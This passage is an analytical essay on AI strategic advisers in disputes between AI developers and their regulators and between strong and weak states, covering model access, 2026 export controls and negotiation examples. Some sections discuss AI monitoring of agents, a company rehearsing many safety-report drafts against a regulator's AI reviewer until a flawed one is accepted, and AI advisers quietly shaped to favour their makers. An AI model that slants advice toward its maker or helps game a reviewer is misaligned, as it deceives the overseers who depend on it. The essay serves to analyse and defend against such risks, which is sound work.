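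Finally, one side may want a deal more than the other even if their advisers are equally good. If the president would be happy to see the agency close, an excellent adviser will tell the legislature so, but the legislature will still have to decide what to give up. Its best protection is that the president needs its consent to spend money, so members who hold together can refuse to fund things he wants more than this cut. With the accounts open, they would also know about the two-month reserve and could prepare for a long standoff instead of expecting the president to back down within two weeks.

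## AI companies and the bodies that regulate them

Suppose that a developer wants to release a new AI model in thirty days, and a safety agency can delay the release if the company's tests are inadequate. The agency's staff want to know whether the tests would have caught a serious fault, and whether the company would go to court over a delay. The company wants to know how strict the agency will be and which concession would satisfy it. Either side could put these questions to an AI strategic adviser, as the president and the legislature could in the budget dispute. But the company makes advisers, and the agency has to get one from somebody, perhaps from the company itself. (Real regulators mostly have weaker powers than this agency, but a simple power makes the example easier to follow.)

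### The developer's head start

A developer can use a model before anyone else. The charts in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* have separate entries for Claude Mythos Preview when only employees had it and after its release. In between, a regulator could not have bought access to the model.

A developer using its own model can also leave out the limits it sets for customers, such as the refusal of the House's Copilot to criticise politicians, which would hinder lobbying. The developer pays only the cost of computing, while an agency pays the list price. The developer's engineers know where the model is overconfident and how to phrase questions to get good answers. They are as well placed as anyone to write the programs and instructions around the model, which mattered greatly in the forecasting contests.

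The company's biggest advantage may be that it knows what went wrong in its own tests, as the president's budget office knew about the unspent reserve. An agency with an equally good model would still have to guess what those problems were.

### AI in the companies' own research

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much they use their models in research. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was smaller. METR, an outside organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also doubts such surveys. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report,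 cites research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from them.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. On Epoch AI's scale, "led" is the second-highest level of automation, at which the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, but Claude did not work without people in any of the areas the company measured.

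OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agent work had totaled less than human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

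At 250 working days a year, $600 a day comes to $150,000 per person. The Congressional Budget Office's entire information technology request for 2027, about $8.9 million, would cover 59 people at that rate. OpenAI presumably pays less, since customer prices normally include a margin. A public body could equip a small team as well as the best-equipped companies do, but hardly its whole staff.

None of this is evidence that the companies use their models to plan lobbying or legal strategy. Researchers soon find out whether an agent's code works, but advice on whether to sue a regulator can take years to prove right or wrong. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's research agents wrote, although counting text understates planning, because a recommendation to abandon a project takes one sentence and the project's code takes thousands of lines.

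One of Anthropic's tests comes a little closer to measuring advice. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It judged Opus 4.5's answer better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice was known to be poor, and its own model did the judging. The result shows that the models are improving at choosing a next step in research, but it is little evidence of whether one could out-think a regulator's lawyers.

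### Lobbying and legal work

As far as is known, AI companies' legal departments use AI for routine work that gives regulators no reason for concern. Anthropic's *Deploying Claude across the legal industry* says that its own lawyers use Claude to mark up contracts and review marketing material. The guide also advertises ready-made tools for regulatory work and litigation, so Anthropic, at least, expects other companies' lawyers to want them. Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry* cites a survey in which 87% of companies' chief lawyers reported that their teams use generative AI, up from 44% a year earlier. OpenAI says it built an internal tool to turn signed contracts into searchable data when the number of contracts it had to review rose from hundreds a month to more than a thousand.

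Better evidence that AI has reached lobbying comes from Congress. Lobby groups and congressional staff now use Claude or ChatGPT to draft bills, according to The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*, a Russian-language summary of American reporting. The drafts then go to the House's Office of Legislative Counsel, and the lawyers there say that correcting them takes longer than writing a bill from scratch. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) also reports this. The office was already stretched, with 61 lawyers and 19 support staff preparing more than 30,000 bills in the last Congress, nearly 500 for each lawyer.

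The errors can be expensive. A former head of the office expects AI to make mistakes when choosing between a tax deduction, a tax credit, an exemption and a grant. Another person pointed out that a bill defining "state" as one of the fifty states excludes Washington, D.C. and tribal lands from a federal program. The lawyers who have to catch such errors have no access to commercial AI tools, but the lobbyists and legislators who send them the drafts do. The office has set up a working group on using AI, starting with legal research.

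So lobbyists have AI tools that a public office lacks, and the drafts they produce with little effort use up its time. This imbalance is real, but it doesn't require a frontier model or strategic skill. These accounts also don't name AI companies among the groups that send the drafts.

AI companies still seem to gain influence mostly through people and money. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired three people with ties to both parties to work on state policy, including Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate Democratic leader. An AI adviser might have suggested hiring her, but it could not have supplied her contacts. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that the companies' lobbying spending spiked in the third quarter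 of 2026.

OpenAI's plan for state AI laws also came from a person, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer and a former Democratic strategist. He told Politico that the company wants several big states to pass similar AI safety laws that the industry can accept, which together would amount to a national standard. He calls this "reverse federalism", and he claimed success in California and New York and named Illinois as the next target. A company's AI advisers could help most in a campaign like this, because somebody has to follow bills in many legislatures at once and adapt an offer to each. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used its models this way, but that is weak reassurance because companies have little reason to publicize AI that plans their lobbying.

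### The AI adoption gap

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob 2025), published by Forethought, gives the most detailed argument that governments will fall behind in adopting AI. It concerns the whole US federal government, but the argument applies more strongly to agencies that regulate AI companies, which are the fastest adopters.

Governments are slow to adopt AI partly for the same reasons they are slow to adopt other technologies. They have few technical specialists, convoluted purchasing rules, old computer systems, strict security needs and burdensome legal requirements. Officials get little reward for modernising and are blamed when an attempt fails. AI also needs well-organised data, and government data is often sensitive, scattered across incompatible systems or still on paper. Technology companies, by contrast, have an incentive to adapt quickly because competitors will overtake them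 if they don't. Success also brings them profits and experience, which make the next step easier.

Vaintrob argues that even a fixed delay can produce a growing gap. If AI improved by the same amount every year, an agency that was always a year late would always be behind by the same amount. If AI improves by more each year, the gap widens. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks a model can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. That is three doublings a year, so by that measure the agency's adviser could handle tasks about an eighth as long as the company's.

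| | Company's adviser | Agency's adviser, one year behind | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 16 hours | 2 hours | 14 hours | 8 to 1 |
| A year later | 128 hours | 16 hours | 112 hours | 8 to 1 |

The difference grows eightfold and the ratio stays the same. Which of them matters depends on the kind of contest. In the simple contest formula only the ratio of strengths counts, so a steady delay under steady doubling would leave the agency's chances where they were. They would fall if the doubling itself got faster, as it has. When task length doubled every seven months, a year's delay meant a ratio of only about 3.3 to 1. (An adviser that can work eight times as long doesn't make its user eight times as strong, so these figures show the direction of the effect and not its size.)

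According to the essay, the gap might not widen, because AI progress could stall, adoption could become a national priority, or the government could take more direct control of AI development.

Its figures date from early 2025, when private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. The number of AI uses that civilian agencies disclosed had more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. According to the Brookings count, the government's total kept growing in 2025, although most of those uses had not got past the pilot stage. At Anthropic, the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. That share isn't comparable with a count of government uses, and Anthropic is a very unusual company, but AI regulators have to keep up with companies like it.

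Another danger of slow adoption is that it may end suddenly. After a foreign government hacks an agency, or a public failure embarrasses the president, officials may rush to automate. By then AI systems would be more capable, and so more dangerous to install without testing, and there might be fewer suppliers. Vaintrob therefore prefers steady adoption now, with technical staff inside government, backup systems, and teams of outside experts ready to join an agency in an emergency. She also wants to require only the most important safeguards and make them easy to follow, because agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis, when they need them most.

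### What critics said about the essay

The most important objection raised in an online discussion of the essay is that governments lack the will to regulate AI rather than the competence. The critic considered SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, well enough written, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Vaintrob replied that regulation needs both will and competence, and that governments are not on track to have enough competence. The critic seems right about passing laws, which is also where the companies spend their lobbying money. Vaintrob has the better case on enforcing them, because even an agency with every legal power has to work out whether a company's tests were any good.

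The same critic worried that officials who depend on AI will be reluctant to restrict it, just as a government that runs on Microsoft Office would hesitate to ban it if it turned out to be dangerous. The author conceded the risk but thought that companies would have even more influence over a government with no expertise of its own, or with only one supplier. Another objection was that government purchases speed up AI development by giving companies more revenue. She reasonably replied that private customers and investors matter far more.

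She said less in response to the complaint that the essay offers no evidence that gradual adoption is much safer than sudden adoption. The claim seems plausible, but nobody in the discussion tested it against past cases, such as how governments adopted earlier software. Other readers thought the essay too gloomy. They argued that governments hold large amounts of private data, can afford large one-off costs, and already hire contractors who adopt AI faster, and that donors could pay for AI analysis that officials are free to use. Contractors would speed up adoption, but the expertise would stay with them rather than with the government.

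### Buying advice from a regulated company

If a regulator rents its AI adviser from a company it regulates, that company can raise the price, withdraw the model and decide how the model behaves. It may also be able to see what the regulator asks. Vaintrob warns that officials might unknowingly rely on systems that someone has shaped, in ways that are hard to detect, to favour an agenda.

McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that the Trump administration plans to use Google's Gemini to draft federal transport regulations. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Waymo, whose driverless taxis the Department of Transportation regulates. Even if nobody tampers with Gemini, its drafts might tend to leave out a duty that is awkward for driverless car companies. A reviewer who checks every sentence could still miss the omission, because people are better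 at spotting a bad clause than a missing one.

Some suppliers don't have this conflict. In July 2025 Virginia's governor ordered all state agencies to use AI from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up, to help cut regulation by a third. That tool also pushes agencies toward one outcome, but an elected governor chose that outcome publicly, and voters could object to it. FiscalNote sells a system that tracks legislation, helps draft it and forecasts whether bills will pass. The company says it has customers in all three branches of the federal government. Smaller suppliers like these reduce a regulator's dependence on the big developers only if their products don't run on those developers' models.

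Using models from several suppliers helps with some questions. If the agency asks three rival companies' models whether to delay one company's release, any bias each model has towards its maker should partly cancel out, and the two competitors' models may even be too harsh. But if it asks whether the law should allow delays at all, every maker has the same interest in the answer. Vaintrob suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it. This would protect the agency against favours but do less about a bias that nobody there has noticed.

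### Testing a model and using it

Regulators and other public bodies have gained access to frontier models, but mostly for safety testing. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, tested a version of Claude. Companies take part in this testing voluntarily. The testers examine whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They can't use this access to get strategic advice, such as how the model's maker would respond to a thirty-day delay.

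| Kind of access | What the agency gets | Can it use the model as an adviser? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Results on dangerous abilities and safeguards | Not normally, since the access is for testing |
| Demands for information | Documents on the model, its training and its risks | No, but these are facts that an adviser needs |
| Outside evaluators in the company | Findings from people who see internal systems | No, because the evaluators work for other organisations |
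| An ordinary subscription | The released model, with the limits set for customers | Yes |

Europe has gone further with compulsory powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model and ask for technical access, including to source code. A company that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are for checking compliance and investigating risks, so the Commission would have to get its own strategic advice elsewhere.

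Such demands also work best for a regulator that already knows what to ask for. For example, after early evidence in August that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, and the computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. But teams moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. An agency that delayed one model to slow the company down would want to know about this shift beforehand, but it could read about it only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

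*When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on how far AI has automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The companies also choose what to count. Anthropic said that in a sample week in July, about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* notes that Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability, which makes the figure conservative, but outsiders cannot redo the sorting to check it.

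Outside evaluators with real access could change that. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised to match this. These are pledges from September 2026, and the companies could later withdraw the access.

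The evaluators would also have a great deal to read. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human, according to Mint. A handful of evaluators could not read the rest without AI, and the most convenient choice would be Claude. They might then become dependent in the same way as the regulator that rents its adviser.

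### Governments that force companies

Governments have tools, including their spending, that no adviser can fully protect a company against. After Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the designation. In this case the customer was trying to remove the supplier's limits, whereas the worry about AI advisers is that suppliers will shape the ones their customers use.

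Regulators can also investigate companies. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their AI partnerships and investments. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in 2025.

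These cases are good evidence that AI companies will not simply outwit the state. A company with a brilliant adviser can predict a subpoena and prepare for it, but it still has to comply. However, presidents and defense ministries hold most of this power, and they need not use it to support regulation. Ghaffary reports that Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. A company could therefore easily out-argue a small safety agency in the same year that the president bullies the company over a military contract. The bullying would not help the agency judge the company's tests, and it might make the company more careful about what it writes down.

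### When the company gives the regulator its best model

Suppose the company in the thirty-day dispute offers the agency free use of its best model, in the same version its own staff use and with as much computing power as the agency wants. The agency's access would then equal the company's in availability, quality and quantity. The offer may be sincere, since a company confident in its tests has good reason to want a competent judge.

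The agency would gain a lot from using the company's adviser for work that people can check. Suppose the company hands over 40,000 pages of test records, and the adviser reads them overnight and reports that the company's summary left out 300 failed runs. Staff can check this against the records, whoever made the adviser. It is harder to notice when the adviser leaves something out, but the agency can test for that too. It can give the adviser one set of records from the company and another from its rivals, each with ten known faults, and count how many it finds in each. If it finds nine in the rivals' records and five in its maker's, the agency should worry that it favors its maker.

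The more serious problem is that the company can use its knowledge of the agency's adviser to test reports before submitting them. Suppose the adviser wrongly accepts a flawed safety report 2% of the time, depending on how the report is worded. The company, or an AI system working for it, could write 100 versions, try each on its own copy of the adviser, and submit one that is accepted. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one version is accepted is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The company might not even think of this as cheating, because any writer would rather send the draft that readers like best.

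A second adviser from another supplier would be a strong defence. If it also wrongly accepts 2% of flawed reports, and the company can't rehearse against it, the chance that the version the company picks gets past both is under 2%. These figures are invented, and the real chance would be higher if both models tend to make the same mistakes. Even a weaker model would do, so the agency should keep its second-best adviser even if it gets the best one for free. It should also keep its instructions to both secret.

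An agency that consults a company's AI model about regulating that company may reveal its plans through its questions. If it asks how the company would react to a ninety-day delay, anyone who sees the request can infer that the agency is considering one. A contract can forbid the company to look at the requests, but the agency would have trouble proving a breach. The agency could instead run the model on its own computers, but the company might reasonably refuse, because the model is its most valuable asset and could be stolen from a government office. Even if the company agreed, within a few months its staff would be using a better model than the agency's copy.

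An AI company that gives its regulator free access to a model may later withdraw it. A new chief executive, for example, may end access after the agency fines the company. If that happens after two years of free advice, the agency may have stopped hiring analysts. A law could guarantee continued access, or the agency could pay for it under a long contract. Until it has one of these protections, the agency should keep enough analysts to do its job without the model, even if less well.

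The agency should accept on those terms and use the model mainly to search records, check calculations and list the questions that the company hasn't answered. It has less reason to rely on the model when deciding how strict to be, because no test with known answers can show whether the model's advice on that question favours its maker, and the company could have rehearsed for the question beforehand. The agency's own staff may also be biased, especially if they hope to work for the company one day, but a legislative committee can at least ask them about it under oath.

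## Strong states and weak states

A regulator that rents an AI adviser from a company can lose it if the company decides to stop providing it. A foreign government also has to worry about the company's own government, which can order the company to stop. The United States gave Anthropic such an order on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic switched off its two best models for everyone.

Suppose a small island state sells fishing rights to a large state. The island would accept anything above $40 million a year, the large state's fleet could pay up to $60 million, and neither side knows the other's limit. The island sends four negotiators and the large state sends forty. Both delegations want an AI strategic adviser to estimate the other side's limit, read the draft agreement and suggest offers, but the companies that sell the best advisers are headquartered in the large state.

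### Computing power, permission and people

States differ in the computing power on their territory, in their offices' permission to use frontier models, and in the people and data that make a model useful.

Computing power is spread very unevenly among countries. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. These shares are rough, because the list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total AI supercomputing power. They also reflect where the machines are, not who uses them. Negotiators for a small island state can rent time in a data centre on another continent for a few dollars, but its owner can refuse to serve them.

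Downloading an open-weight model removes only part of this dependence. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, notes that running such models at scale requires either chips that major powers control or a commercial cloud provider, and some of those providers are based in the same countries. But four negotiators need little computing power, so a ministry could run a decent model for them on a few machines of its own.

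Permission to use AI models is harder to measure because each developer sets its own rules. One example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company never put on general sale. In April 2026 about 40 organisations could use it, and the only one outside the United States was Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). By June about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had access, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The United Nations has 193 members, so most states had no organisation with access.

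The gap in people and data is the hardest to measure. The World Bank notes that half of the visits to ChatGPT came from middle-income countries before the service was six months old, whereas the internet took about 20 years to reach lower-income countries. But about three quarters of the world's people live in middle-income countries, so they still made fewer visits per person than the rest of the world. Those visits could also be for homework or recipes, so they don't show whether any ministry uses AI well. Government records in many developing countries are scattered across agencies and informal systems, in dozens or hundreds of languages. An island state's fishing records, for example, may be on paper in a filing cabinet, where its AI adviser can't read them.

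### Who got the restricted models of 2026

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because it can find flaws in programs and combine them into complete attacks. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, Anthropic reported that Mythos built a working attack on its own 72.4% of the time, while the earlier Opus 4.6 almost never did. The chosen organisations, which included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, could use Mythos only for defence, under a programme named Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 critical flaws in one month and could share their findings with outsiders, so excluded countries got some of the benefit.

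In June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for selected organisations, had some of them lifted. Four days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all customers to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the government's letter gave no details, but that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter, argued that rival models on sale could find the same minor flaws.

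Foreign hospitals and water companies may also have lost their access partly because of a political dispute between Anthropic and the US government. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, Amazon had been in contact with the government about the weakness before the order. But Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon earlier that year, and The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that President Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke".

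The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France a few days later. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that safe use of the best models was in the interest of both Europe and the United States. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, wanted all countries to have access to the technology and said that Europe had to catch up. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could switch off their products overnight. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, had similar concerns. The leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Clubic reports that they reached no agreement, and that Washington rejected a request for a bilateral exemption.

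By 27 June the United States had authorised limited access to Mythos 5, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). It withdrew the export controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, but only approved organisations could use Mythos 5.

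The table adds the two other restricted models of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model | First outside users | Who decided | Access since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | About 40 organisations, nearly all American | Anthropic | Anthropic widened the programme to about 150 organisations by June |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | Anthropic, then the US government | Blocked in June; approved organisations since then; the EU's cyber agency from September |
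| Advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra (September) | Members of OpenAI's cyber-defence programme | OpenAI, after a voluntary White House review | OpenAI launched a specialised GPT-6 Cyber in November |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September) | The US government and selected cybersecurity partners | Google | Paying customers from 13 October |

OpenAI classified Astra as its first model with "critical" hacking ability because in tests it found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). Ordinary paying customers got Astra soon after the first cybersecurity customers, but people on the free and cheapest plans did not, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra modelini duyurdu! Üst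 düzey güvenlik açıklarını buluyor* reports Sam Altman as saying that officials had asked for no changes to its safeguards. Two months later OpenAI released a version for security research, built to stay within the scope of the research, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (2026). Google restricted Argon for the shortest time, opening it to paying customers after 13 days, according to البديل's *جيميني 4 أرغون* (2026).

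Access can widen slowly even for a rich bloc like the European Union. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. Months of argument over the terms followed, and ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA couldn't use. The British institute that had been among the first foreign testers couldn't use it either, according to an anonymous source in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing Astra by 11 September.

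### What hacking ability has to do with advice

Most of these restrictions had little direct effect on strategic advice. A foreign ministry that lost Fable 5 in June could still use Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In the bargaining tests described earlier, newer models didn't always negotiate better, so the island would probably have lost little by falling back on the older one. But it would have needed a technician to notice the problem and switch models, and its four negotiators may not have brought one.

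Argon is a closer case, because Google built it for legal and financial work as well as software, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. By Google's own figures, it is far ahead of Astra and Fable 5.1 on knowledge work. If those figures are right, a few organisations had a better tool for reading contracts than anyone else for about two weeks, which could matter to someone whose contract was due then. However, Google chose those organisations for their work on cybersecurity, and no public evidence shows that any of them used the model in a negotiation.

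The indirect effect could be much larger. Someone who can break into the island's email can read the delegation's instructions, see that its lowest price is $40 million, and offer $41 million without having to forecast the price. No adviser can win back the other $19 million if the island doesn't know what happened. The island therefore has more reason to want a model like Mythos to defend its files than to give it advice. I am inferring this from what these models can do, and I know of no reason to think a particular state has done it.

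The June order was also the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review. Officials justified it by the risk of hacking, but a future administration could try the same controls on a model that is unusually good at planning or persuasion.

### Treaties, trade and debt

Weak states have long negotiated against better-advised opponents. Zambia hired the investment bank Lazard in 2020 to help restructure its foreign debt because its creditors had their own experts. In the bargaining experiments, agents on stronger models got better prices, which gives some support to the fear that AI will worsen this imbalance. But only the weakest models often accepted contracts that lost money. Getting a decent adviser, instead of none or a very poor one, should therefore protect a small state far more than upgrading from a decent adviser to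 the best.

These experiments involved second-hand goods and simulated orders. How far they apply to states depends on what is under negotiation.

The outcome of a trade deal usually depends most on what each side can do without it. If another fleet would pay the island $45 million, the island can refuse anything less, however clever the large state's adviser is. The island's own adviser may be most useful for finding that other fleet. A country that sells most of its exports to one market has no such alternative, and an adviser will mostly just confirm that.

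Debt talks are different because the weaker side holds many of the secrets. A borrowing government knows its own accounts better than its creditors do. If a creditor's adviser can work out the government's real revenue from customs records, satellite images and ministers' speeches, the borrower loses one of its few advantages. It may still gain if both sides can then agree on payments the country can afford. But governments in trouble often prefer to hide how bad things are, and a well-informed creditor makes those governments worse off, even if their citizens would benefit from an early settlement.

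In a large treaty conference, small states have votes but too few people to follow all the negotiations. Several groups may be drafting at once, and a delegation of four can't sit in all of them. AI can read every draft overnight and flag a clause that affects fishing, but it can't take part in the informal conversations between delegates where much of the bargaining happens. The developers of NegotiateCOP, an AI tool for the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, aimed it at small delegations that struggled to get through the official documents. A search tool like this can save them a great deal of reading, but that may not change the text that everyone signs.

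The claim that weak states will lose is plausible when the stronger side's adviser uncovers something the weaker side had hidden, but less convincing when both sides are reading the same draft.

### The case for the small ministry

The optimistic argument starts from how little analysis a small foreign ministry has now. Suppose that the draft fishing agreement and its annexes run to 3,000 pages. A person who reads 250 pages a day needs 12 days, and the four negotiators together need three, during which they do nothing else. At about 700 tokens (short pieces of words) a page, an AI system has to read 2.1 million tokens. At the later price that Business Today gives for Argon, $4 per million, this costs $8.40. Even if the negotiators ask 100 questions that each require reading everything again, the bill is $840, less than many delegations spend on one flight. (Answers cost extra, and some languages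 need more tokens than English.)

The large state can also use an AI adviser to read the draft, but it already had 40 people to do that. In the simple contest formula, the weaker side gains when advisers add the same strength to both sides, but not when they multiply the strength each side already has. Reading a long draft probably adds about the same strength to both, since both end up knowing what is in it. Analysing thousands of private catch reports multiplies the large state's existing strength, because only the large state has those reports.

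Small states can also adopt new tools faster. A minister with a staff of thirty can do so in a week, whereas a large foreign service may spend a year on security reviews. But an inexperienced team may use the advice badly. In the Kenyan business trial, struggling owners did worse after receiving much the same advice as successful ones. If an adviser suggested that the island threaten to close its waters, experienced diplomats would know whether anyone would believe the threat, but a new team might make it without knowing.

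The World Bank takes a similar middle position on development in general. It argues that AI can give poor countries access to scarce expertise, but that they must adapt the tools they buy to local languages, institutions and data. For the island, this might mean scanning its old agreements, writing down what retired negotiators remember, and teaching the four delegates which answers to check, all of which would cost much less than a data centre.

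### The threat of being cut off

In the fishing talks, the large state could put a new form of pressure on the island by ordering its companies to stop serving it. If the island's AI adviser wins it terms worth an extra $10 million a year, the island might concede up to that much to keep the adviser. But if the island has an open-weight model ready that would win it an extra $8 million a year, being cut off would cost it only $2 million. The threat would then be worth a fifth as much, even if the island never uses the substitute.

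*AI's Political Impact* argues that when a country depends heavily on another, that dependence can shape its technology choices even without an explicit threat. Its example is genetically modified crops. States with close ties to the European Union tended to be early to ratify the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safety of these crops, while states closer to the United States ratified late or never. The chapter describes a similar pattern in Pax Silica, an American initiative of 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI. Its 14 listed signatories, including India, Japan and Britain, mostly rely on the United States for defence and trade. They may also have joined for investment, so the pattern is only limited evidence that dependence influenced their decisions.

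The timing of an interruption matters more than its length. An 18-day ban imposed at a random time of year would overlap a given final week of talks only about 7% of the time, but a government that chooses the date can make sure it does. The June ban wasn't aimed at any negotiation, as far as anyone knows, and it affected allies and Americans alike.

The order's bluntness also shows why such threats have limits. Macron argued that customers who fear a sudden cut-off will buy elsewhere, and the United States wants other countries to use its technology. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his opinion matters to American companies because he sells an alternative. A quieter way to apply pressure is to delay new versions, as happened to ENISA with Mythos 5.1. This does less harm to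 the supplier, and the customer can't easily tell pressure from ordinary caution.

### What middle powers can do

Middle powers are states such as Germany, India or Canada that have money and skilled people but don't lead in AI. They have more options than the island, but each option has a drawback.

Weaker states can build their own AI systems. The European Commission plans AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) and laws to support European chip and cloud companies, though critics quoted in The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* say Europe remains years behind. *AI's Political Impact* is sceptical of such plans, particularly for developing countries. A national data centre usually still runs on foreign chips and software, and a foreign cloud provider may still have to obey its home country's courts. Data centres also use a lot of resources and provoke local opposition,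 as in Johor in Malaysia. A private developer facing opposition can move to another country, but a government that promised national independence still has to pay. If every country builds its own version, each pays more, because AI gets cheaper with scale.

A state that mainly wants strategic advice can avoid most of this expense. It can take an existing model, adapt it to its own files, and run it in a government building. The model will lag behind the frontier, which probably matters less for reading treaties than for finding flaws in software.

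Buying AI from several suppliers costs less than building it, but it protects a country less if one government can give orders to all of them. If each of three companies has an independent 5% chance of cutting off a customer in a given year, the chance that all three do so is about 1 in 8,000. If the 5% comes from one government that can give orders to all three, the chance stays at 5%. This was a real risk in June, because Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). To gain much safety, a middle power has to buy from companies in different countries. That may mean using Chinese technology alongside American, which can bring conflicting rules, systems that don't work together, and objections from both governments.

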